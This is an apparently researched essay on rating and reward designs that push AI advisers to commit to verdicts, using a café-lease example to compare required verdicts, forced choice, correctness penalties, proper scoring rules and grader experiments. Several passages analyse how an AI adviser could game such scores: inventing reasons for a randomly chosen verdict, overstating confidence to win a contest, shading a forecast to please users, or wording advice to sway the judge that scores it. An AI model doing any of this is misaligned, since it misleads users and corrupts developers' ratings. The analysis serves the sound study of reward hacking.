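# Rating designs that force AI advice to commit: required verdicts, forced choice, and scoring by decisions and outcomes

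## What noncommittal advice is and how ratings can penalize it

People ask AI systems whether to take a job, sell a house or see a doctor, and the companies that build these systems improve them partly by collecting ratings of their answers. The grader may be a person or another model. An answer can lay out every side of a question fluently and fairly, recommend nothing, and still be rated highly because nothing in it is wrong. Developers and researchers can discourage such answers by requiring a recommendation, removing the option to stay neutral, or judging advice by what people do with it and how things turn out. Each of these methods changes which answers are rewarded, and the change is not always an improvement.

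### One question, four replies

A café owner with one profitable shop has found a second site and asks an AI adviser whether to sign the lease. The adviser might reply in any of these ways:

- "A second site would spread your costs and make your name better known. It would also stretch your staff and add a second rent to pay through a slow winter. Much depends on your goals and your appetite for risk."
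- "Sign. The street is busy at breakfast, the rent is close to what you pay now, and your manager can run the first shop without you."
- "Sign, but I am only slightly in favour. The breakfast trade looks good and the winter trade worries me."
- "Sign only if the landlord grants a one-year break clause, so that you can leave after a year. Without the clause, walk away."

An answer's verdict is its bottom-line recommendation or judgment. The survey of pros and cons is noncommittal because the owner asked for a verdict and it doesn't give one. A stranger who read the survey couldn't say what the adviser thinks the owner should do, and the same quick check works for other replies.

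"Only slightly in favour" is a hedge, which is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim. The reply still gives a verdict, and the hedge adds to it, since an owner who reads "slightly" may bargain harder over the rent or keep more cash in reserve. If the decision is close, dropping the word makes the advice worse. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A hedge therefore lowers an answer by one place when the adviser is right and raises it by one place when the adviser is wrong, which is about what one would want. The same document recommended "I think" for an adviser with a leading guess that could well be mistaken, and "I don't know" for an adviser with no leading guess.

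"I don't know" is an abstention, an explicit statement that the adviser will give no verdict. In the café case, the adviser might say, "I can't recommend either way without seeing your accounts." That may annoy the owner, but they learn that they have no recommendation yet and can send the accounts or ring an accountant. The survey includes no such statement and looks like a finished answer. Anthropic makes much the same distinction in the constitution it wrote to guide its Claude models. Claude can decline to share an opinion and remain honest, but "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" violate its honesty norms. This wording depends on motive, but a grader sees only the text, so a definition for use in ratings has to depend on whether the verdict is there.

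The break-clause reply is a conditional verdict: it tells the owner what to do in either case, and the owner can find out which case applies by calling the landlord. A conditional answer is still noncommittal if the owner can't check the condition without already having the judgment they came for. For example, "Sign if you expect the site to do well" leaves the owner to answer their own question.

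Of these replies, a rating should penalize only the survey. A rating that also penalizes hedges, abstentions and conditions will train an adviser to sound sure, to guess, and to leave out conditions such as the break clause.

Vagueness often accompanies a missing verdict, but it is a separate fault. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, describe vague answers as broad statements that touch many aspects superficially. Their example is the claim that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", as opposed to the specific claim that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. An answer that surveys the options can give the rent to the penny and still recommend nothing, while "Sign, it will be good for the business" is vague but commits completely. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models used as graders favour vague answers more than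 people do, and they suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties because they are harder to falsify. Missing verdicts may escape penalties for the same reason, since they are even harder to falsify.

Existing measuring tools don't always separate honest hedges from missing verdicts. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) scores hedging from 0 to 4, and the description of the top level begins "Avoids commitment." That scale treats the survey as a more extreme case of "slightly in favour", so training against high scores would reduce honest hedges along with missing verdicts. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a model judge, a language model prompted to score answers, to separate suggestive wording such as "you could consider" from verdicts and commands. This distinction is based on tone, so "you might want to sign this one" counts as suggestive even though any reader can tell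 which option the adviser favours.

The labels in *Hidden Commitment* (2026) come closer to what a rating of advice needs. A model answers a question from two documents that contradict each other, and a judge sorts the answers into three groups: those that pick a side without mentioning the contradiction, those that mention it but still lean one way, and those that mention it and leave it unresolved. "Sign, but the winter trade worries me" would belong in the second group. The first label also identifies firm verdicts that leave out the evidence against them, a fault that is easy to overlook when the goal is to penalize noncommittal answers.

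### When a question calls for a verdict

The same survey would be a good answer to "What should I think about before signing?" An answer is noncommittal only when the user asks for a verdict, so someone has to decide whether the user did. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) includes a prompt that helps with this by having a model read a user's first message and decide whether the user wants advice, a recommendation or delegation on a real personal decision. The model must judge by meaning, not phrasing, so a user who never writes "recommend" can still count. The café owner clearly qualifies. The category is broader than requests for a verdict, though, because it also includes people who want a plan or an itinerary.

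Developers don't want a verdict on everything, either. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gave a balanced comparison as the right reply to a user who asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder. It classed telling a user with changed feelings that "things are over" as a violation, because this answers the question for the user. It also classed "This is a complex question" as a violation when the question was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values on 29 October 2026, and according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the new framework models should help users make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the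 detailed style guidance but kept the rule of approaching questions objectively.

People disagree about what respect for the user requires. Some think a verdict from a system that talks to millions of people crowds out their own judgment. Anthropic's constitution, though it discourages evasion, also calls for balanced perspectives where relevant and for wariness about promoting Claude's own views. Others think someone who asks for a recommendation and gets a list of considerations has received less than they asked for. The second view seems stronger for the lease, because the owner asked, the matter is practical, and a recommendation to sign, with reasons, leaves them as free to refuse as before. The case for a verdict is much weaker for abortion law or a failing marriage, and a rating that requires verdicts everywhere will conflict with the developer's own rules.

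### How graders' ratings become training

The two main forms of rating are scoring each answer alone, say from 1 to 5, and picking the better of two answers to the same question. Many products also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from users. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep separate scores as supplementary information. Some procedures collect both scores and comparisons. For *Command A* (2025), the report on a business-oriented language model, annotators first scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, then chose "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer, or "Tie".

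Comparisons become training through a reward model, which is a model that learns from graders' preferences to give any answer a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to one question, the probability that a grader prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

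Only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose 62 graders in 100 prefer the café survey to the plain "Sign". The reward model fits those choices best by scoring the survey about 0.5 higher. The developer then has the adviser write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the adviser so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the survey scores higher every time, strong enough training can make the adviser write surveys almost always, even though only 62 graders in 100 preferred them.

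Ratings also affect development outside training, when a company uses them to choose between versions of a model. *Command A* compares models by their win rate against a fixed competitor. A version that dodges questions gracefully could win such a comparison and be released to customers.

Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is better only than the alternative shown. If both answers about the lease are noncommittal surveys, the rater picks the tidier one, and it enters the training data as a preferred answer.

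Written rules can influence this process through the raters. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers who work on human feedback. It is hard to know how much such a document shapes the finished model. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a companion to the textbook, describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

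### Designs that make a missing verdict cost something

A developer can discourage noncommittal advice through the adviser's instructions, the choice of answers to compare, or the criteria for success.

- The plainest design requires a verdict. The adviser must include "sign" or "don't sign" somewhere in the answer, or graders must mark down any answer without one. The order is a further choice, since a verdict-first format puts the recommendation before the reasons and an explanation-first format puts it after them.
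- Forced choice goes further and cuts the reply down to fixed options, with no neutral option and no right to decline. The adviser ticks "sign" or "don't sign", and the break clause has nowhere to go.
- In a matched-verdict comparison the grader sees two answers that both say "sign". Agreement with the verdict can't decide between them, so the reasons have to.
- Decision-scored advice gets its rating from readers' choices. People facing a lease decision read the answer and choose, and the score depends on how good their choices are.
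- Outcome-scored advice waits to see whether the second café makes money. If the adviser states a probability of success, the developer can apply a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when they report their true probability.

### Forcing the adviser and forcing the grader

"Forced choice" can mean that the adviser must include a verdict in the answer, or that the grader must pick a winner when comparing answers. An early eight-point scale for rating Anthropic's models had no midpoint and so, as Lambert puts it, "forces a direction", whereas a five-point scale with a tie in the middle lets the grader favor neither answer.

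Forcing a grader to choose between two answers does not by itself make the adviser commit. If both answers to a question about a lease list considerations without giving a verdict, and ties are forbidden, one of them still wins, perhaps for its layout. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could pick either answer, call a tie, or choose "Both bad / cannot judge". When the user asked for a verdict and neither answer gives one, "both bad" is the right label, but a grader can only use it if the design includes it. Scoring answers separately also lets graders avoid choosing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a model judge can in effect abstain by giving two answers the same score, while a direct comparison nearly always favors one of them.

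Even when graders can call a tie, the analyst has to decide how to count it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) sets out three options: drop the ties, split each one as half a vote per side, or count them all against one side. Suppose ten graders compare "Sign" with the survey, and four prefer "Sign", two prefer the survey and four call a tie. "Sign" gets 67% of the votes if the analyst drops the ties, 60% if they are split, and 40% if they count against it. The same opinions can therefore make the committed answer win or lose, depending on how the analyst counts ties.

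A single prompt can both penalize an adviser for not committing and forbid the judge from declaring a tie. *Beacon* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), includes instructions for a model judge that read "You must penalize passive and non-committal answers" and, later, "You MUST choose one." Under the same prompt, a reply that proposes direct action is "always superior" to one that recommends waiting. Advice to sign a lease would therefore beat "Don't sign this year", even though both are valid verdicts.

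### What to ask of each design

That last rule encourages gaming, which means raising the score without improving the advice, whether or not anyone intends it. An adviser trained under it could simply learn to recommend action. So each design raises two questions: what does it gain over an ordinary rating, and how could an adviser score well under it while advising badly?

The easiest way to meet a requirement for a verdict is to pick one at random. The 2025 Model Spec included an approved example in which a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin and has landed on "YES". The joke is honest because the user can see that the choice is arbitrary. An adviser that had learned only that answers with verdicts score higher could choose at random whether to recommend the lease, write "Sign", and add three plausible reasons without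 telling the user how it chose.

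## Theory: what each scoring rule rewards

Simple arithmetic usually shows which reply earns the highest expected score under a scoring rule, before any model is trained. The calculations below assume an adviser that always gives that reply. No real system does this exactly, but training on a score pushes systems in that direction.

### Ratings by agreement

Suppose 60% of graders think the café owner should sign the lease and 40% think the owner shouldn't. Each grader gives 1 to an answer whose verdict they share, 0 to an answer whose verdict they reject, and 0.7 to a fair survey of both sides. "Sign" then averages 0.6 and "Don't sign" averages 0.4. The survey gets the highest average, 0.7, because no grader objects to it much.

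These numbers are only an illustration (a later section covers how graders really treat such answers), but the result doesn't depend on them much. The survey scores higher than a verdict whenever its rating is higher than the share of graders in the larger camp. If the survey is rated 0.7, the adviser commits only when more than 70% of graders already agree. It therefore avoids verdicts on questions that divide graders, even when the evidence is good enough that an accountant could settle the question in an hour.

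If the survey is banned, the best-scoring reply left is "Sign", at 0.6. That score doesn't depend on whether signing is wise, so an adviser that is 90% sure the site will fail still earns 0.6 for "Sign" and 0.4 for saying what it believes. If the graders are experienced café owners, the majority is probably right more often than not, and the ban helps. If the graders are guessing, the owner gets a firm recommendation based on no more knowledge than the survey was.

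An adviser can beat all of these scores by guessing which verdict each grader prefers and giving it. An owner who writes "I've found a wonderful second site, should I sign?" has more or less stated a preference. If the adviser guesses correctly 85% of the time, it averages 0.85, with or without the ban.

Using comparisons instead of scores can change which answer wins, even when the graders' tastes stay the same. If these graders choose between the survey and "Sign", the 60% who favour signing choose "Sign" and the other 40% choose the survey, so "Sign" wins despite its lower average score. The comparison counts how many graders prefer each answer but, unlike an average, ignores how much the losing side dislikes the winner. A developer who switches from scores to comparisons might therefore get rid of the survey without any rule about verdicts, but the majority's opinion would again replace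 it.

### Scoring by correctness

The obvious fix is to score the verdict against the facts. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If an adviser has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any beliefs the model might hold, and argues that it helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence.

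They also checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, is the closest to a rating of advice, since model judges score replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. The judges are told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score lower than an answer containing made-up facts.

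The effect on real models can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. Plain accuracy ranks o4-mini first, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

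The size of the penalty determines how sure an adviser should be before it answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence the developer wants to require. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

and this holds exactly when $p > t$. For a required confidence of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An adviser with a belief of 0.55 would expect $0.55 - 0.45 \times 3 = -0.80$ from answering, so it should abstain. With no penalty it would expect 0.55 and should answer, and with a penalty of 1 it would expect 0.10 and should still answer.

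The 2025 preprint of this work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the rule in plain words in each question. It mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, although its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds, so an adviser that is 70% sure would answer when the developer wanted it to abstain. The 2026 version has the right figure and adds an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and an abstention earns $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, an adviser that is 55% sure should abstain, because a certain 0.75 is better than a 55% chance of 1.

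When applied to advice, this rule can fail to distinguish a survey from an abstention. A survey gives no verdict, so a grader whose only labels are correct, wrong and abstained will probably mark it as abstained. At a belief of 0.55, the survey then earns 0, while an honest guess loses 0.80 on average. The rule therefore discourages surveys only when the adviser's belief is above the threshold. A developer who wants the adviser to say "I can't recommend either way without your accounts" instead of giving a survey has to score the two differently, for example 0 for the abstention and −0.1 for the survey. This deduction doesn't encourage guessing, because the adviser can still abstain and score 0.

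### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into the question, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given. In their test, four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining every time, which scores zero.

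Stating the penalty changed which techniques looked worth adopting. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. With a stated penalty of 1, the technique raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Other experiments found weaker responses to the stakes. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six older models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In the most extreme condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6–42% of the time. They refused 93–99% of the time when given a pure gamble with the same payoffs and no question. Apparently they could work out the best choice, but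 didn't do so while also answering a question. Using separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer raised scores substantially when the penalty for errors was large. On hard science questions with a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. When the penalty was small, separate prompts lowered average scores slightly.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and saw almost no change in how often models abstained. They then had each model state its confidence, and decided for it whether to answer or abstain by applying the correct threshold to that number. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, with GPT-5-mini going from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten still scored worse than they would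 have by always abstaining, because their stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91% on questions it mostly got wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's confidence predicts when it abstains, and that large models abstain more as the confidence required to answer rises. But the models don't apply the stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions required only 10% confidence.

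A large rise in abstention may have little to do with the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models were reacting to the wording, so a developer who looked only at the abstention rate would have wrongly concluded that they understood the penalty.

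Keeping the threshold outside the adviser may work better, so that one system writes the answer and another decides whether to show it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to judge the answers of one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Reinforcement learning on the penalty rule itself brought no consistent gains, though the amount of training was small. On a second set of questions, the selector still did worse than always abstaining. Moon also found that an outside threshold tuned on one question set could do worse than always abstaining when applied to another.

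That is a serious problem for advice. Researchers can tune a selector for trivia against an answer key, but nobody has a few thousand café leases labelled by whether the tenant should have signed.

### What a bare verdict hides

A lease has stakes of its own, so the developer needn't choose a threshold arbitrarily. Say the second café makes £100,000 if demand holds and loses £80,000 if it doesn't. If demand holds with probability $p$, signing is worth on average, in thousands of pounds,

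$$100p - 80(1-p) = 180p - 80,$$

and this is positive when $p$ is above 80/180, or about 0.444.

At $p = 0.45$, signing is worth £1,000 on average, with a 55% chance of losing £80,000. At $p = 0.95$, it is worth £91,000. The right verdict is "Sign" in both cases, so an owner given only the verdict can't tell which case applies. An owner whom an £80,000 loss would bankrupt should refuse the first site and take the second. A more cautious business that would lose £160,000 on a failure has a threshold of 160/260, about 0.615, so "Sign" is the wrong verdict for it at $p = 0.45$. All of these owners could have used a stated probability to make the right decision for their own circumstances.

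Correctness scores lose the same information. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, compares a model that puts 97% probability on the correct option with one that puts 26% on it and about 25% on each of the others. Both get full marks for accuracy. Burns points out that penalties with a threshold don't fix this, because they treat all answers on the same side of the threshold alike.

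Burns's replacement uses all the probabilities. It subtracts the probability on wrong answers from the probability on the correct answer, then shrinks the result towards zero as the model puts more weight on "I don't know". This separates the two models, but an adviser can raise its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If it believes "demand holds" at 0.55 and "demand fails" at 0.45, reporting those numbers gives an expected score of 0.01, while claiming certainty that demand will hold gives 0.10. Burns designed the score to discourage confident errors, not to elicit exact probabilities, and it would be a poor choice for a developer who wants honest probabilities.

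### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules are designed to encourage honest reports. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, singles out strictly proper rules, under which every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. Under other proper rules, some dishonest reports can tie with the honest one.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared error. If the adviser reports $r$ and believes $p$, the penalty is $(1-r)^2$ when demand holds and $r^2$ when it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

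$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The adviser can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the adviser reports what it believes. An adviser that believes 0.45 and reports 0.95, perhaps to sound decisive, raises its expected penalty from about 0.25 to about 0.50.

Squared error may look like a statistician's arbitrary choice, with no connection to anybody's lease. In fact it adds up the payoffs of decisions. Take a reader who acts whenever the forecast is above some personal threshold $t$. Acting gains the reader $1-t$ if the event happens and costs $t$ if it doesn't, while staying put brings 0. (This is the penalty rule from the last few pages, rescaled.) Now imagine a crowd of readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all of whom see the forecast $r$. Those with thresholds below $r$ act. If the event happens, the crowd's average payoff is

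$$\int_0^r (1-t)\,dt = r - \tfrac{1}{2}r^2,$$

and if it doesn't, the average is $-\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$. A perfect forecast would have brought ½ in the first case and 0 in the second. The shortfall is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)^2$ or $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$, which is exactly half the Brier penalty.

Other proper rules correspond to other crowds. Moon, citing earlier work in statistics, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of these threshold scores. A rule that puts most of its weight near 0.444 would suit an adviser used only for leases like this one.

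Conversely, any decision problem gives a proper scoring rule if the reader makes the best choice according to the forecast and the forecast is scored by the reader's payoff. The rule is proper because an honest forecast leads the reader to the choice that the adviser also thinks is best, but it may not be strictly proper. For the lease, the best expected payoff at belief $p$ is the larger of 0 and $180p - 80$, which graphs as two straight lines that meet at 0.444. Boutilier sets out the standard result that a rule is strictly proper only if this graph curves everywhere. Along a straight stretch, the adviser can misreport without changing the score. For example, forecasts of 0.45 and 0.95 earn the same score because both get the lease signed.

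Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example with rain forecasts. A forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The average error is 0.2, but a reader who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what the reader does. A reader who takes one at 30% or above would carry it on all the 40% days, when the true 20% chance of rain is too low to justify it. Hu and Wu measure forecasts by the loss to the worst-affected reader, over every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that this loss is between the square of the average error and twice the average error, which in this example is between 0.04 and 0.4.

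A developer who rates advice by readers' decisions should therefore vary the stakes. If every test reader faces the same lease, the adviser only has to get the probability on the correct side of 0.444. Some developers might prefer to score the probabilities that readers report after reading the advice, which a later section covers.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

All of this assumes that the adviser cares only about its score. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. An ordinary proper scoring rule no longer guarantees an honest forecast, because slightly overstating the chance of rain might bring the owner business.

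An AI adviser acquires a stake like this if its developer trains it on both forecast accuracy and user approval. Suppose owners like hearing "Sign", and each signing adds 0.02 to the adviser's reward. If the adviser believes the probability is 0.40, its honest advice is "Don't sign". Reporting 0.45 would persuade the owner to sign and raise the expected Brier penalty by only $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, so the adviser gains by lying. At a belief of 0.10, reporting 0.45 would raise the expected penalty by 0.1225, which is more than the 0.02 gain. Squared error penalizes small lies very lightly, so the incentive to lie is concentrated in close decisions, where the owner most needs an honest number.

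Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that, added to the private benefit, makes a proper scoring rule. The decision-maker must know the benefit to do this. When they know it only roughly, Boutilier shows how to limit the damage, notably by giving the combined score more curvature near the decision threshold, so that small lies there reduce the forecaster's expected total by more.

### Scoring a recommendation by its result

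Forecasts of demand can be checked whatever decision is made, as in Boutilier's example, where the mayor's choice doesn't affect whether it rains. This isn't true of recommendations, because if the café owner declines the lease, nobody learns how the site would have done.

Suppose a developer waits a year and marks each recommendation right or wrong. The declined sites have no result to mark. If the developer drops them, the adviser is scored only on the sites it recommended, and it can protect its record by recommending only near-certainties. A site with a 60% chance of success is worth £28,000 on average to the owner, but recommending it would lower a 90% success rate. Counting every declined site as a correct call is worse, because "Don't sign" then always earns full marks. Counting them all as errors makes "Sign" score higher even for a site with a 5% chance.

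Scoring in money avoids this. If the adviser's score is the café's actual profit or loss when the owner signs and 0 when the owner declines, "Sign" has the higher expected score exactly when the expected profit from signing is positive. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with the general result, in which the expert chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. But somebody has to measure how well things turned out, including whatever the owner cares about that isn't in the accounts, and the owner still gets only a verdict.

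Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice. Their example, which Hudson repeats, can be adapted to an owner choosing between two café sites, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens at the chosen site. If it reports honestly, the owner takes the first site and the adviser expects −0.69. If it claims that the first site has only a 20% chance, the owner takes the second, where failure is easier to predict, and the adviser expects −0.56. The false forecast is never tested because the first site never opens. Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that the decision-maker can fix this by choosing partly at random, giving every option some chance.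 Hudson doubts that people would stick to this, since they would sometimes have to take an option they know to be bad, and would have to know the exact probability with which they take each one.

Randomizing could be expensive in the lease example. Signing for a site with a 10% chance of success loses £62,000 on average, and the owner would occasionally have to do it just to keep the adviser honest. Randomizing makes more sense when mistakes do little harm, such as when choosing which of two recipes to try.

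Hudson's alternative is to make two advisers compete. Each forecasts both sites, the owner uses the higher forecast for each site, and each adviser earns its own score minus its rival's. If one adviser claims 20% for the first site while the other honestly says 50%, the owner still takes the first site, and the dishonest adviser ends up about 0.22 behind. Steering the owner towards a predictable site no longer helps, because it makes the rival's forecast more accurate by the same amount. Hudson proves the result for advisers that all know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment. Two real advisers would often disagree in good faith, and using the higher forecast would then lead the owner to sign some bad leases.

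Advice can also affect its own score by influencing whoever decides what counts as success. An adviser might write "Sign; the real test is whether you open by spring", and a model judge that reads this a year later may well mark an unprofitable café as a success because it opened in March. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes letting the advice shape the decision but preventing an adviser's own report from shaping the label that decides its reward. For the café, the judge would see the accounts and not the original advice. Della Penna also shows that if the report still has some influence on the label, the advantage of honest reporting shrinks at most in proportion to how far the report can shift the label.

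### Contests with one winner

Subtracting a rival's score from an adviser's still rewards honest forecasts, but giving a prize to the top scorer does not, even if the underlying rule is strictly proper. Suppose 100 advisers forecast whether each of six café sites will succeed, and the lowest total Brier penalty wins. The sites succeed or fail independently, and every adviser believes each has a 60% chance of success. If everyone reports 0.6, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize.

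One adviser now reports 0.7 for every site. It beats the other 99 whenever at least four of the six sites succeed, which happens 54% of the time. This raises its expected penalty from 1.44 to 1.50, but the prize doesn't depend on expected penalties. Claiming that all six sites are certain to succeed is much less accurate, with an expected penalty of 2.40, but still wins 23% of the time. The prize rewards advisers for differing from the crowd. An adviser that reported 0.5 everywhere, against its own belief, would win whenever three or fewer sites succeed, or 46% of the time. Once the rivals realize this, they change their reports too, and the reports scatter instead of settling at 0.6.

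Adding questions stops large exaggerations from improving an adviser's chance of winning, but small ones still help. With sixty sites, an adviser who reports 0.62 for every site beats a field of honest advisers about 45% of the time. In practice, rivals hold different beliefs, so an honest adviser's chance of winning is higher than 1% and exaggerating helps less.

A developer who trains many versions of an adviser and releases the one with the best score is running this kind of contest. The versions come from the same model and data, so their beliefs are probably close together, as in the example. Even if none is trying to win, some may happen to overstate their confidence, and one of those has a good chance of getting the best score and being released. Rewarding advisers by the difference in scores removes the advantage of overstating. Against honest rivals, the adviser that reports 0.7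 then loses 0.06 on average. If the developer can release only one version, retesting the top few on fresh questions would expose many of those that won by luck.

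## Experiments on graders: when hedging wins and when it loses

The last section assumed that every grader gives the café survey 0.7. Experiments on real graders seem to give conflicting evidence on whether that is realistic. In some, grading models choose the vaguer of two answers. In others, adding "I'm not sure" to a correct answer often makes it lose to a wrong one.

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. Vague content, hedged wording and a missing verdict are separate features of an answer, and a grader can dislike one but reward another. Most experiments vary only one of the three.

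### Vague answers

The best evidence that graders reward vagueness comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the result to make it specific again, and graders compared the two rewrites. Any polish that rewriting adds should therefore be in both answers. Comparing existing vague and specific answers would prove little, because the vague ones might also be longer or more polished.

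Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. For each grading model, the researchers then calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the model picked the vaguer version, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differed from the human majority's. Skew alone can miss disagreement, since a model and the human majority could each pick the vaguer version in 50 of 100 pairs and still disagree on every pair.

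On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the vague versions more often than people did.

The people in the study didn't share the reward models' preferences. Across the five features tested (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models seem to exaggerate small regularities in their training data, so if an adviser learned its vagueness from one, telling human raters to be stricter may do little good. All four reward models were trained on the same comparisons, though, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

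The vagueness test is limited evidence about advice because none of its 100 questions asked for help with a decision, such as whether to sign a lease. Of these, 78 were human-written questions about research on language processing, and the researchers generated the other 22 to match. They chose scientific questions because a vague answer to one is plainly a bad answer. A vague explanation of a training method leaves out the facts, but an answer about a lease can include every fact and still not recommend whether to sign. The experiment shows that model graders can reward answers that lack content, but not whether they also reward answers that lack only a recommendation.

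### Hedged answers

Hedges produce the opposite result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense questions with known answers. The hedged answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank answers as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec does, from direct and correct down to direct and wrong.

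None of the five models kept to it. They all preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An adviser trained against such a model would learn to drop "I'm not sure", which would do the most harm on the questions it gets wrong.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had already found this bias in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and uncertain ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99% that people will prefer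 the plain one.

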